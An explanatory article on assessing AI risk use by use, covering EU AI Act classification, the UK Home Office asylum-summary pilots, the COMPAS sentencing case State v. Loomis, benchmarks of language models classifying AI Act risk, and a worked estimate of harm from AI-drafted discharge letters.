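# Assessing the risk of an AI system use by use, including uses its developer did not intend

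## Why one AI system carries different risks in different uses

Use-based risk assessment means judging an AI system separately for each job it is given, rather than grading the technology once. The European Union's AI Act largely takes this approach, applying its strictest duties on permitted systems to particular uses. Some buyers of AI reason similarly. A task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, worked through three examples: drafting police reports, helping public defenders and classifying prisoners. Roberts (2026) explains in *Critical Case Studies* that the examples don't rate any product in the abstract, because the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose, on which population and under how much oversight.

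An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs; a large language model, for instance, takes in text and produces text. An AI system is the model together with the interface, instructions, data and safeguards through which people use it. Two systems that share a model can still differ a good deal in risk if only one has a check on its output. The provider develops or commissions the system and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it under its own authority. A software firm might be the provider of a summarising tool, and a hospital its deployer.

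A use is more specific than a task such as summarising text, because it also includes a purpose, a setting, the users and the people affected. The intended purpose is the use the provider means the system for, as shown in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Any other use is off-label, whether well meant or malicious.

Hazard, harm and risk are distinct, though ordinary speech uses them interchangeably. A hazard is a possible source of damage, such as a language model's tendency to leave out an important sentence. Harm is the damage itself. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The same hazard can pose very different risks in different uses.

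### What changes when the use changes

Suppose an office and an immigration department use the same language model to summarise text. The office condenses a weekly meeting into a page of notes, while the immigration department condenses the interview in which an asylum applicant explains why they fled. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, ran two eight-week pilots in 2024 of a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

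Errors affect different people in different uses. Bad meeting notes mostly annoy the people who attended, and they probably chose the tool. A bad asylum summary can harm the applicant, who did not choose the tool and does not learn when caseworkers use it, according to *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, an event notice from SOAS, a London university. Applicants' accounts may also be harder to summarise correctly. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper from the campaign group Open Rights Group, points to added risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation where an interviewee's first language is not English.

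Risk also depends on the decision that the output informs. Meeting notes may settle who books a room, while an asylum file settles whether a state gives someone protection, though people disagree about how much of that decision rests on the summary. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the tool as an aid that caseworkers cannot use to decide a claim. Lawyers, in an opinion reported by the immigration-law information service EIN, stress that the tool writes new text for the decision-maker to consider, whereas an index would only point to the old text. Both descriptions can be true, because a caseworker who makes every decision personally may still first read about the claim in the model's wording. In the 11 interviews that the Home Office held after the second pilot, no caseworker felt that the summary had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence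 because it is hard to notice the influence of a fact that the summary left out.

The risk of a use depends partly on whether the user can spot the system's mistakes, and expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee that. Someone who attended a meeting can spot a wrong line in AI-written notes of it without any training, but a caseworker who knows asylum law thoroughly may be unable to tell from a fluent paragraph that the model has left out a date.

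Whether anyone notices errors in time depends on how the deployer has arranged the work. Colleagues read meeting notes the same afternoon and object to mistakes. The designers of the asylum summaries simplified the pilot by leaving out references to the transcript, so checking a claim meant searching the transcript for it. Technical specialists also read every summary before any caseworker saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse, but that finding covers only summaries that had passed this review. Rolling out the same model without the specialists would be a different use with a different risk.

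Mistakes are easier to undo in some uses than in others. Someone can correct an error in meeting notes with an email. An error in an asylum applicant's file can contribute to a refusal, and although the applicant can often appeal, a correction may come too late if the state has already sent them back to the people they fled.

Risk also depends on scale. A tool that summarises a team's own notes serves one team, whereas 90,686 asylum cases were waiting for an initial decision at the end of 2024, according to official data cited by the campaign group Foxglove. If the tool had summarised one interview for each case at the pilot's 9% failure rate, about 8,000 summaries would have been faulty. A single model may also mishandle the same kind of account every time, whereas the mistakes of a hundred tired caseworkers will vary.

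The last step is to test the system on the kinds of cases the use will involve. A week's trial is probably enough for meeting notes. The asylum pilots covered 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, in two units that the department chose because they were available. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the groups, but there were too few cases to check every characteristic. The evaluation therefore gives little reassurance about, for example, applicants whose nationality is rare among asylum seekers.

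These factors multiply rather than add. The chance that an error does harm is roughly the chance that the model makes it, times the chance that nobody catches it, times the chance that the decision depends on it. A 9% failure rate might be tolerable in meeting notes, where the other two chances are small.

### COMPAS in the courtroom

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), an older and simpler kind of software, shows what can happen when a system moves between uses. The company Northpointe (now equivant) built this scoring tool for prison and probation services. It combines information from 137 questions (Severson, 2026, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*) and gives scores from 1 to 10, including one for the likelihood of a new offence. Corrections staff were supposed to use it when placing offenders, supervising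 them and planning their treatment. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes its creator, Tim Brennan, as saying "I wanted to stay away from the courts".

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. The department's officers also write the background reports that judges read before sentencing. They added COMPAS scores to these reports as extra pages, so the scores reached judges without anyone rebuilding the system.

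In early 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report showed high risk on all three of its scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent reoffending. In the background report that included these scores, the corrections department cautioned that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as a factor in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison and five of supervision.

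Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not test the COMPAS formula because the company kept it as a trade secret, that the scores described groups of offenders and not him, and that they took gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence. The trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS counted against Loomis.

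The justices did set limits. A judge may weigh a score, as one factor among several, when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and when setting the conditions of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

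- The company keeps secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's own population.
- Northpointe developed the tool for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

A criminal sentence is meant to punish and deter as well as to prevent reoffending. A forecast of reoffending has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves, so even a perfectly accurate score would be the wrong tool for deciding that. A tool's accuracy in its old use may therefore not show whether it suits a new one.

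This distinction is hard to apply in practice. A judge who rules out probation because an offender cannot safely stay in the community, a question on which the score may count, also sends that person to prison, a decision on which it may not. Chief Justice Roggensack, concurring, tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An appeal court has little besides the judge's own account to show which of the two happened. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, and admitted that the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, had not understood COMPAS itself.

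The warnings drew criticism at once. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that a judge who learns that studies have "raised questions" still has no idea how far to discount the score. It also raises the problem of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have seen. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reaches the same view. However, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a thesis using Wisconsin data, found that risk levels may not correspond to sentence lengths, which suggests that judges often depart from the tool. I don't think this settles the question, since a score can raise a sentence without fully determining it.

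The accuracy of the scores was also in dispute. Two months before the ruling, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Of those whom COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again; of those marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20% did so. The tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, note that COMPAS uses new arrests as a stand-in for reoffending, and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. A false alarm may send someone to a course they did not need if the score only helps to plan treatment, but it may add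 years to their prison term if the score is used at sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stood. The company, equivant, welcomed the outcome in a website notice titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, telling readers that the state could keep using COMPAS to aid judges with sentencing. Marketing is evidence of intended purpose, so sentencing, which the tool's creator had wanted to avoid, was by then becoming an intended use. Severson counts hundreds of American jurisdictions that use the tool for pretrial, sentencing or correctional decisions. In the European Union, predicting reoffending is now a high-risk use under the AI Act.

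Some deployers test the tool for the specific job they use it for. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to decide where to house inmates. Most earlier studies had checked whether it predicted crimes after release, which is of little help to a jail, so Severson tested it against misconduct inside the jail across 40,170 bookings. Wisconsin was slower, and had used COMPAS statewide for more than four years when its Department of Corrections issued *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a notice to staff about comparing offenders with the state's own population.

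### Where "off-label" comes from, and three kinds of it

The term "off-label" comes from medicine. A regulator approves a drug for certain conditions, doses and patients, and the label lists them. Doctors may generally prescribe the drug for other uses, often with good reason. The analogy is useful because "off-label" means that the evidence behind the approval does not cover the use, not that the use is wrong or illegal.

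Beyond that, the comparison with drugs is weaker. A regulator checks a drug's label against clinical trials, but the provider of an AI system usually writes its own statement of intended use, and can make it narrow to avoid blame or broad to win customers. Anybody can put a chatbot to a new use, without anyone in the role of the licensed doctor who prescribes a drug. Patients can usually refuse a drug, but Loomis could not refuse his score. A provider can also change a model overnight, unlike a pill's formula, so last year's experience with an off-label use may no longer apply.

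Off-label uses also differ from one another, and a safeguard that prevents harm in one may not work in another. Using COMPAS in the courtroom was well-meant repurposing. Officials openly applied a tool built for one decision to a different one, hoping for better sentences. People who do this have no reason to hide it and will often cooperate. It is sensible to treat the new purpose as a new use, and to assess and test it before anyone's liberty depends on it.

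Reliance beyond the tested role is harder to see because the official purpose never changes. The asylum summary is meant to refresh the memory of a caseworker who also works from the transcript, but under time pressure a caseworker might stop opening the transcript. Nobody has decided to adopt a new use, so there is no obvious moment to assess it. In the pilot, caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, but it is impossible to tell from the timing alone whether they navigated the transcripts more quickly or read less of them. The remedies are changes to daily work, such as links from each statement to its place in the transcript, regular checks of finished decisions, and targets that leave time to read.

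Malicious misuse requires different safeguards. A blackmailer could run the same summariser over stolen emails, looking for secrets. User training and warning labels won't stop someone who intends harm and will lie about the purpose if asked. Access controls, monitoring for suspicious patterns, refusals built into the system, and criminal law can help. These measures can also hinder legitimate users, since a lawyer sifting a client's correspondence for evidence may look very much like the blackmailer to the provider.

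## Describing a use and finding its legal risk class

The lawyer and the blackmailer run the same summariser over the same kind of files, so naming only the software does not distinguish their uses. An assessor has to describe each use in enough detail that a colleague could look up its legal class and reach the same answer.

In 2023, Golpayegani and colleagues proposed describing a use with five facts that an assessment under the EU AI Act needs. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) defines the domain as the industry or sector, the purpose as the goal, and the capability as what the technology does. The AI user operates the system, and the AI subject is the person it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a system used in health (domain) tracks mood and stress (capability) to improve well-being (purpose). Mental health professionals are the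 AI users, and their patients are the AI subjects. The AI user often works for the deployer, as a recruiter works for the company that licensed the software.

Suppose a software firm advertises a product as "AI for HR". The phrase gives a domain and nothing else, and the product might contain three quite different uses:

| | Ranking applicants | Answering questions about leave | Reading mood on video calls |
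|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Employment | Employment | Employment |
| Purpose | Choose whom to interview | Tell staff what leave they are owed and how to book it | Find out which employees are unhappy |
| Capability | Scores CVs against a job description | Finds and rewords passages of the staff handbook | Infers emotions from faces and voices |
| AI user | Recruiters | Employees | Managers |
| AI subject | Job applicants | The same employees | Everyone on the call |

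The law treats the CV ranker as high-risk, bans the mood reader and barely regulates the leave assistant. A buyer who knew only that the product was for HR could not have predicted how the law would treat each use.

Purpose is usually the hardest part to pin down. "Supports recruiters" could mean tidying the layout of a CV or screening out applicants. An assessor can fill in the purpose row from the provider's documents, and should note where they conflict. If the manual describes a filing tool but the sales page advertises one that picks the ten best candidates, the sales page also counts towards the system's purpose.

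Five facts are enough to find a use's legal risk class, but not to estimate its harm. That also depends on the scale of the use, who checks the output and how easily someone can undo a mistake. These three factors accounted for most of the difference in harm between meeting notes and asylum summaries.

### Is it an AI system, and is the practice banned?

Under the Act, the provider must classify its own system before putting it on the market. National market surveillance authorities, which regulate products on sale, supervise the classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives providers and authorities worked examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the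 consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission meant to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the examples could still change.

The first step is to check whether the tool is an AI system. Under Article 3 of the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that uses its input to infer how to produce an output, for example a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content. The definition allows for varying levels of autonomy, and a system may or may not adapt after release, so whether a tool qualifies depends mostly on whether it infers. A leave calculator that subtracts days taken from days owed, using a formula written by a programmer, does not infer, so the procedure ends there. All three HR uses in the table rely on trained models, so they go on to the next step.

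Article 5 bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine of them:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV for faces, to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
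- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The mood reader stops here, because it recognises emotions at work. (The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, but finding out who is unhappy is neither.)

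These short labels can mislead, because most of the bans come with conditions. The ban on predicting crime, for example, covers predictions based solely on profiling someone or on their personality traits. It doesn't cover software that helps a person assess, from objective and verifiable facts, whether a suspect was involved in a crime. Much other prediction of offending and reoffending, which is what COMPAS is used for, is therefore lawful in principle and classed as high-risk. An assessor who sees a use that resembles a banned practice should read the full text of Article 5 before deciding whether the use is banned.

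The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban on intimate images with effect from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system meant for making such images. A provider also breaks it by offering a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. High-risk classification depends on what the provider intends, but this ban also covers providers who did not intend an obvious misuse and failed to guard against it.

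### Regulated products and their safety components

A permitted use can be high-risk because product-safety law covers the system or because Annex III of the Act lists the use. In both cases, the provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and technical documents, build in human oversight, and make the system adequately accurate and secure.

Article 6(1) applies to products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this article if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission's examples include the AI in a surgical robot.

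In many cases, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on whether it counts as a "safety component". The European Union narrowed that term in July 2026 because it thought the old definition could make too many systems high-risk. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control does not count. For example, a system that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but one that chooses which lift to send to a floor is not, provided that its failure would at worst cause a long wait.

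The amendment also excludes from Article 6(1) any product that needs third-party assessment only because of a risk that doesn't affect health, such as radio interference. AI safety components in machinery stay in the high-risk class, but most of the AI Act will not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The draft guidelines came out seven weeks before the EU adopted the amendment, so anyone using them for a product should check their advice against the amended text.

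### The list in Annex III

Neither the CV ranker nor the leave assistant is a regulated product, so either could be high-risk only under Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is one the annex names, and the European Commission treats the list of uses as exhaustive.

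The annex lists two groups of employment uses: recruiting or selecting people, and managing relationships at work, such as promotion and dismissal. The CV ranker clearly belongs to the first group. The leave assistant is also used in employment but belongs to neither. Its provider must still let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, under the Act's transparency rules, but the heavy duties do not apply.

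Small changes to the AI user or the AI subject can move a use on or off the list. A system that assesses the creditworthiness of individual people is high-risk, but one that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, so the use falls outside the law enforcement area. If the police delegated the same work to the firm, it would be acting for them, and the law enforcement entries could apply even if the software were identical.

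A system's legal risk class depends on the use its provider intends, so a system can be high-risk before anyone uses it. The Commission does not accept terms of service that rule out high-risk uses if the provider's advertising promotes them. Providers that market a system for almost any use also risk having it classed as high-risk. Under Article 25, a company that adapts another provider's system, not previously high-risk, to a listed high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

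Having a human in the loop does not lower the class, though many people expect it to. In the European Commission's reading, the class depends at this stage only on whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and a person checking the output does not change what the output is for. Ranking CVs is still a listed use even if recruiters approve every rejection by hand. This reading also makes practical sense, because human oversight is one of the duties that the high-risk class imposes. If oversight removed a system from the class, a provider could escape all the other duties by fulfilling that one. Human involvement can matter later, as evidence that the system's own task is a minor one.

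Being on the list does not make a use lawful either. A border agency's risk assessment tool might meet every requirement for high-risk systems and still violate data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The fixed list lets a provider look up a use's risk class without estimating any probabilities. The Commission reviews the list every year, but a new harmful use stays outside the high-risk class until the Commission adds it, which takes a formal legal act and must meet the conditions in Article 7. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also names sensitive areas, but it counts a system in one of them as "high-impact" only if the system may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. A Korean provider therefore has to judge the potential harm before it knows the class. This approach is more flexible, but it gives honest assessors more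 room to disagree.

### Four exemptions, and the profiling rule

Some systems fall under a listed use but do so little that they hardly affect anyone's case. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt such a system if it does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
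- performs a task that prepares for an assessment

The exemptions apply only to uses in Annex III, so they do not cover safety components of products. A provider that meets one condition does not have to show separately that its system is harmless, and the European Commission accepts that some risks may remain. The Commission therefore reads the conditions narrowly and looks in each case at whether the system materially influences the outcome of the decision.

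Sorting school applications is its simplest example of a procedural task. School admission is on the list, but software that sorts applications by the grade the child would enter, using what the family wrote on the form, can be exempt because it doesn't judge the child. Software that assessed applicants' suitability would not be exempt.

In the visa example, a filing tool can scan each document, convert it to text, put it into fixed folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates without losing its exemption. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents by their value, hides any of them, labels some as "less useful", proposes a next step or comments on whether the applicant is credible. Because any of these features might look like a small improvement, a provider could add one in a routine update without noticing that the system's legal class had changed.

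The Home Office's asylum summariser is a good test of these lines, although Britain is outside the EU. Helping officials examine asylum applications is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the tool would be covered even if, as the minister argues in its defence, it only assists caseworkers and cannot decide a claim. The provider would need an exemption, and the one for preparatory tasks looks closest. The Commission's example of such a task is a system that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, which qualifies because it neither analyses nor evaluates the individual case. A summary of an applicant's interview deals with the individual case, and the model selects which facts to keep. The tool would therefore probably be high-risk, though a provider could reply that its summaries contain no recommendations.

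Under the guidelines, whether a task counts as preparatory depends on how close its output comes to the decision. Indexing, searching and linking files usually qualify, but making a specific recommendation or evaluating the case does not, even if an official remains free to ignore the output.

The exemption for improving finished work depends on what counts as improvement. A system may flag contradictions in a completed decision or connect each conclusion to the evidence for it. Proposing a substantially different decision goes beyond improvement, as does any change that alters someone's rights or legal position.

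Pattern detection allows the system a little more influence. A school might use software to find anomalies in a teacher's grading, or a public office might compare this year's eligibility checks with earlier ones. People must finish their own assessment first. The system may then compare their decision with earlier ones and explain any discrepancy, but it may not work out criteria from the old decisions and propose a new answer. Someone must also review the matter properly, looking again at the original evidence as well as the system's flag.

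None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. AI processing is always automated, so in practice the provider has to decide whether the system uses personal data and whether it evaluates anyone. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it may not involve judging them or predicting anything about them. A customs system that uses container numbers, routes and payment methods to assess whether goods comply with the rules is not profiling, because it evaluates consignments rather than people.

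In one of the European Commission's examples, the profiling is easy to overlook. An employer uses AI to find recruitment decisions that depart from company policy, which could qualify as pattern detection. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who ran the interviews. That is profiling, so the system loses the exemption, even though it profiles staff rather than applicants. An assessor who had listed only "applicants" under AI subject would have missed the profiling.

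The CV ranker cannot be exempt. Scoring or ranking applications is more than a narrow procedural task, and predicting from personal data how well someone would do a job is profiling, which rules out an exemption on its own. A tool that only sorted applications by the vacancy each person had applied for could be exempt.

A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, show that reasoning to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment simplified the registration but kept it. Without registration, authorities would have little chance of finding a provider that had wrongly exempted itself.

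### Systems that work together

Products often chain several components, each of which may look harmless alone. A recruitment product might use one component to extract text from CVs, another to match the text to a job description, and a third to write to the best-matching candidates. The text extractor might well be exempt as a procedural tool if it were sold separately.

The European Commission treats such a chain as a single AI system if its components' combined purpose is on the list, or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. An exemption for one component then no longer applies. Otherwise a provider could split a CV ranker into five procedural tasks and claim an exemption for each.

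The same rule covers agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, often using other software. Suppose a manager tells an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent searches the applications, drafts a comparison, checks the interviewers' diaries and sends out invitations. Checking a diary is clerical, but it is part of a series of actions whose purpose is recruitment, so the assessor classifies the series as a whole.

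The Commission allows a procedural tool connected to a high-risk system to keep its exemption if the tool does not structure or supply anything that materially influences an individual case. A tool that archives applications after the company has filled the job would probably pass this test. The test is harder to apply to agents because the same agent may archive files and later compare candidates. Describing each use separately accounts for this better than describing the product as a whole.

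### When the rules apply

The EU has delayed the high-risk rules. Those for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later, until the European Union changed both dates. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
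| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Late technical standards were a large part of the reason. A provider that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so companies wanted the standards before the duties began. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then one standard, on quality management, had come out, and the rest were still in preparation.

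The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date in 2027 or 2028. The grace period applies to a type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the date can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The threshold for a significant change will matter a great deal for software whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months. The draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, which is out of date.

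A company that classifies its CV ranker today is therefore preparing for duties that begin in December 2027, but the ban that covers the mood reader has applied since February 2025.

### How reliably people and models classify uses

Because the procedure looks mechanical, researchers have tried giving it to language models. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, built a test set of 339 short scenarios, each with a role, an intended use, a type of system, its input data and a domain. They classified each scenario as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. They gave the scenarios to a fairly small language model that could look up relevant articles of the AI Act before answering.

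The results are given as F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*), the share of the model's "high-risk" answers that were right, with recall (*R*), the share of high-risk scenarios that it found. The formula is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a perfect score is 1 and a low value for either precision or recall lowers the score. For the high-risk class, precision was 0.82 and recall was 0.88, which gives an F1 of 0.85. The F1 scores for the other classes were 0.87 for prohibited practices, 0.65 for limited risk and 0.45 for minimal risk. The model classified only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios correctly, and when it made a mistake, it usually put a use in too high a risk class.

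These numbers probably overstate the model's ability, because a different language model wrote the scenarios and was instructed to make each one fit its class. One prohibited example describes a platform that nudges shoppers "without their conscious awareness", which is close to the wording of the ban. Real providers do not describe their products this way. The researchers checked the scenarios and found some that could belong to more than one class, and they say legal experts still need to validate them. The weak results for the lower risk classes may also be partly due to the labels, because the team defined limited risk partly by Article 10, on data governance, which sets rules for high-risk systems.

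Constantinides and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, by having it sort 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices into unacceptable, high and low risk. All the uses were written in the five-part format. Two of the researchers also sorted them by hand and classed 80, or 58%, as high risk. GPT-4's classifications differed from theirs on about 15% of the uses, and an outside specialist in the Act confirmed that the model was wrong in those cases.

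In all of these errors, GPT-4 classed a high-risk use as low-risk. The uses concerned vulnerable groups, personalisation, government and democracy, and critical infrastructure. Fifteen per cent of 138 is about 21 uses, so the model missed roughly a quarter of the 80 that the researchers considered high-risk. That is much worse than the overall accuracy of 85% suggests. Missing a high-risk use is also more dangerous than the opposite error, because a provider who trusted the answer would skip every duty that the high-risk class imposes. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs.

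The 58% figure also calls for caution because the uses covered 46 domains chosen with the Act in mind, so they don't represent what is on sale. The team also worked from a draft of the Act and its proposed amendments. They counted a wristband that lets parents follow a child's location as high-risk because it may affect vulnerable people. In the final Act, a use must match an entry in Annex III, and affecting children is not an entry. Some of the 80 uses counted as high-risk would probably not be high-risk today.

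People often disagreed with one another too. The same team recruited nine people in the EU who worked in legal roles and had three of them judge each use. All three agreed on only 48% of the uses. They tended to agree on familiar uses, such as mobile payments, and to disagree about new technologies and the tracking of children and elderly people.

The participants might have agreed even less if they had judged each use before seeing GPT-4's label. Instead, they saw the label first and then said whether they accepted it, which invites the anchoring that critics feared when judges see a COMPAS score. By majority view, they overruled the model on 10 of the 138 uses, about half as many as the researchers had. Each participant worked through 46 uses in 40 minutes to an hour, spending about a minute on each, while also matching every use to the United Nations' development goals. We can't infer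 from nine people recruited online how often specialists with a full file would disagree. Still, a second assessor can do little with a bare label such as "high-risk". The five-part description and the step of the procedure that settled the class at least let that person find where the two assessors disagree.

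## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is

A provider that has classified its CV ranker as high-risk knows which duties it must meet, but not how many people the ranker will harm, or how badly. The EU's legislators drew up the classes by judging whole categories of use, so a ranker that handles fifty applications a year for a bakery is in the same class as one that handles two million for a chain of warehouses. An assessor judges one specific use, taking into account its volume, users and safeguards.

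The EU AI Act calls for concrete estimates of risk. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission must compare risks before it adds a use to Annex III. But the Act doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds no method in the Commission's guidelines either, and proposes one that fits the Act's structure.

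On one reading, the EU AI Act asks the assessor to make two comparisons. The assessor first weighs the possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights against the system's purpose. This explains why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical and safety reasons, even though it is just as intrusive in those cases. The assessor then weighs the remaining risk against what regulation would cost providers, deployers and authorities. The system belongs in the least strict risk class that keeps this balance acceptable.

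Both weighings need a figure, or at least a rating, for the risk. The simplest candidate is expected risk, which multiplies the probability *P*(*E*) of each harmful event *E* by its severity *s*(*E*) and adds up the results, giving Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*). Gasiola and colleagues object that this gives a low score to an extremely severe harm if it is improbable enough. They prefer a severity-first approach, in which the assessor rates severity and then estimates probability only for harms above some threshold. They argue that this is closer to the Act, whose ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions but doesn't depend on how probable the harm is.

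The order changes the result because an assessor who starts with probability may discard a rare disaster before considering how bad it would be. The paper gives no threshold for severity, so the assessor has to choose one and defend it. But to judge whether a second reader for its AI-written letters is worth paying for, a hospital has to multiply the severity of the harm by its probability.

### A worked example: meeting notes and discharge letters

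An estimate starts with a scenario, a short account of how a fault could end in harm. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell family doctors about a patient's treatment and next steps. The model leaves a newly prescribed blood thinner out of a letter. The hospital doctor signs the letter without noticing, the family doctor prescribes a painkiller that is dangerous to take with the blood thinner, and the patient bleeds.

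Any step in this chain can fail to happen, so ISO (2020), the international standards body, warns makers of medical devices that the probability of a fault is not the probability of harm. One omission can also have several outcomes, from a wasted appointment to a death. Van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, advises manufacturers to assess each outcome separately, including the milder ones, because they may be common enough to pose a greater total risk than the severe ones.

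In this illustrative example, the same summariser makes 10,000 summaries a month in an office and 10,000 in a hospital, and 2% of them have a serious omission.

| | Meeting notes | Discharge letters |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious omissions (2%) | 200 | 200 |
| Share that someone catches | 90% | 60% |
| Omissions that get through | 20 | 80 |
| Consequence | Each costs an hour | 5% injure someone |
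| Expected harm a month | 20 lost hours | 4 injuries |

The expected number of injuries from the letters is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *h*, where *N* is the number of letters, *e* is the share with a serious omission, *c* is the share of those omissions that someone catches, and *h* is the share of uncaught omissions that injure a patient. That gives 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 4. The model performs equally well in both places, but the office loses half a week of one person's time and the hospital injures 48 people a year.

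The exposure, *N*, is usually easy to find in the deployer's own records, but the error rate is harder to find. Published figures are a poor substitute for a local test. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates of hallucination (invented content) from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the one in Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, which also gives an omission rate of 3.45%. Both of that study's rates are per sentence, based on 12,999 sentences annotated by clinicians. If hallucinations occurred at random in 1.47% of sentences, about a quarter of 20-sentence letters would contain at least one, though many might be trivial.

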